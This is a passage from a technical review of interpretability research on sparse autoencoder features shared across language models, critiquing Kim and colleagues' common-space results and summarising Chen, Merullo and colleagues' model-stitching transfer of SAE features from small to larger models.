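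The agreement is weak evidence that the models have the same features, because the adapters could account for all of it. An SAE is a fixed function, so if the adapters have already moved two models' activations to nearly the same point, the SAE will give them similar features. The experiment does show that nearly linear adapters are enough to bring these models' activations together, which would not be possible if the models held very different information.

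The shared SAE also harms the models' predictions more than its summary score suggests. Kim and colleagues report that it retains 94% to 99% of the usefulness of a dedicated SAE, but they measure this against setting the activations to zero, the same lenient baseline used for the 98.2% score of GPT-4's dictionary. Replacing activations with the shared SAE's approximation raised the prediction loss two to six times as much as a dedicated SAE did. For Qwen, the loss rose by 0.349 with the shared SAE and 0.061 with a dedicated one.

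The models were also chosen for their compatibility. Before building the common space, the researchers tested whether a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B was accurate enough to pick out the right text from 4,096. Of the nine candidates they list, four got about 99% right and were used in the main study. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, got less than 5% right. That division seems too sharp to reflect how similar the models' features are. Ognev and colleagues added a smaller Gemma 3 model to their dictionary without much difficulty once they allowed for its unusual magnitudes, so the linear map may have failed for a similar technical reason. Either way, the results come from models that had already passed a test of similarity.

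This study covers the widest range of model sizes of any work on shared dictionaries. Kim and colleagues attached ten further models, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, to the frozen common space. Even for the largest, retrieval found the right text among thousands almost every time. But translating its activations into the common space and back recovered only 59% of their variance, compared with 98% for the smallest. Some of that loss probably occurs because large models have more than 3,072 dimensions. Kim and colleagues report the overlap of SAE features only for the original five models, so the results for the other ten concern whole activations rather than individual features.

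### Moving features from a small model to a larger one

The studies so far mostly compare models of similar size. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) worked from small to large, the direction that matters most here. They took an SAE trained on a small model and tried to use it in a larger one from the same family. The pairs were Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

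Their tool is a "stitch", a pair of simple maps between the two models' residual streams. One goes up from the small model to the large one and the other goes down:

up(h) = h P↑ + b↑  and  down(h) = h P↓ + b↓

The maps were trained to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same text, and to invert each other as closely as possible. To use the small model's SAE in the large model, one maps the large model's activation into the small model's space, runs the SAE, and maps the output back. Together these steps form an SAE for the large model, in which a feature with direction d in the small model has direction d P↑, where P↑ is the map from the small model to the large one. Training the maps doesn't involve features, so unlike training a shared dictionary, it can't reward features for matching.

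The transferred SAEs worked better than chance but much worse than SAEs trained on the large model. In Gemma-2-9B, they left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that features from the narrower Gemma-2-2B can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, so they cannot capture what the larger model represents in the other 1,280.

A more direct test of the maps gave a similar result. The researchers ran the early layers of one model, translated the activation, and used the later layers of the other model to finish the prediction. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and much worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Going from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one gave 3.28, which is worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as close to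 those of the original models, which is a fair description of the GPT-2 result but overstates the Gemma one.

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training a new one. On Pythia-160m, training that started from the transferred features of Pythia-70m reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from random directions, even counting the computation used to train the stitch. The features also moved less during training, so many had started near a useful position. The reduction assumes that the small model's SAE has already been trained. Small dictionaries see no reduction, because training the stitch takes more computation than it saves.

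Other tools gave mixed results. Classifiers built on the small Pythia model usually worked on the larger one with little loss. In the Gemma models, directions that make the model answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and badly for others, with few in between. They tended to transfer better for more common languages. Directions that make the model follow formatting instructions transferred less well.

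Chen and colleagues then asked which features survive the transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about someone fostering cats, dogs and fish. Features that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and those that fired on only some versions counted as semantic. For each feature, they then computed the attribution scores described earlier in GPT-2 small and, after the transfer, in GPT-2 medium, and correlated the two.

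Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Some semantic features transferred very well and others hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while the parts that handle the structure of language stay much the same. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one pair of models and on attribution scores, which depend heavily on when features fire.

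The one-layer model's base64 and DNA features would probably count as semantic by this test, because rewriting a sentence with different content would remove the base64 or DNA. That would put them in the group with divided results, and the group's average can't predict the result for these particular features.

The same method could test one-layer features directly. A researcher could train a map from a large model's activations to the MLP activations of a one-layer model, run the one-layer model's SAE on the output, and see whether its base64 feature fires on base64 text. This would show whether the large model's activations contain the information behind the small model's feature, even if the large model's own SAE divides that information up differently. Repeating the experiment on a large model with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the text alone. The two models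 would differ in size by far more than the two Gemma models, which differ fourfold.
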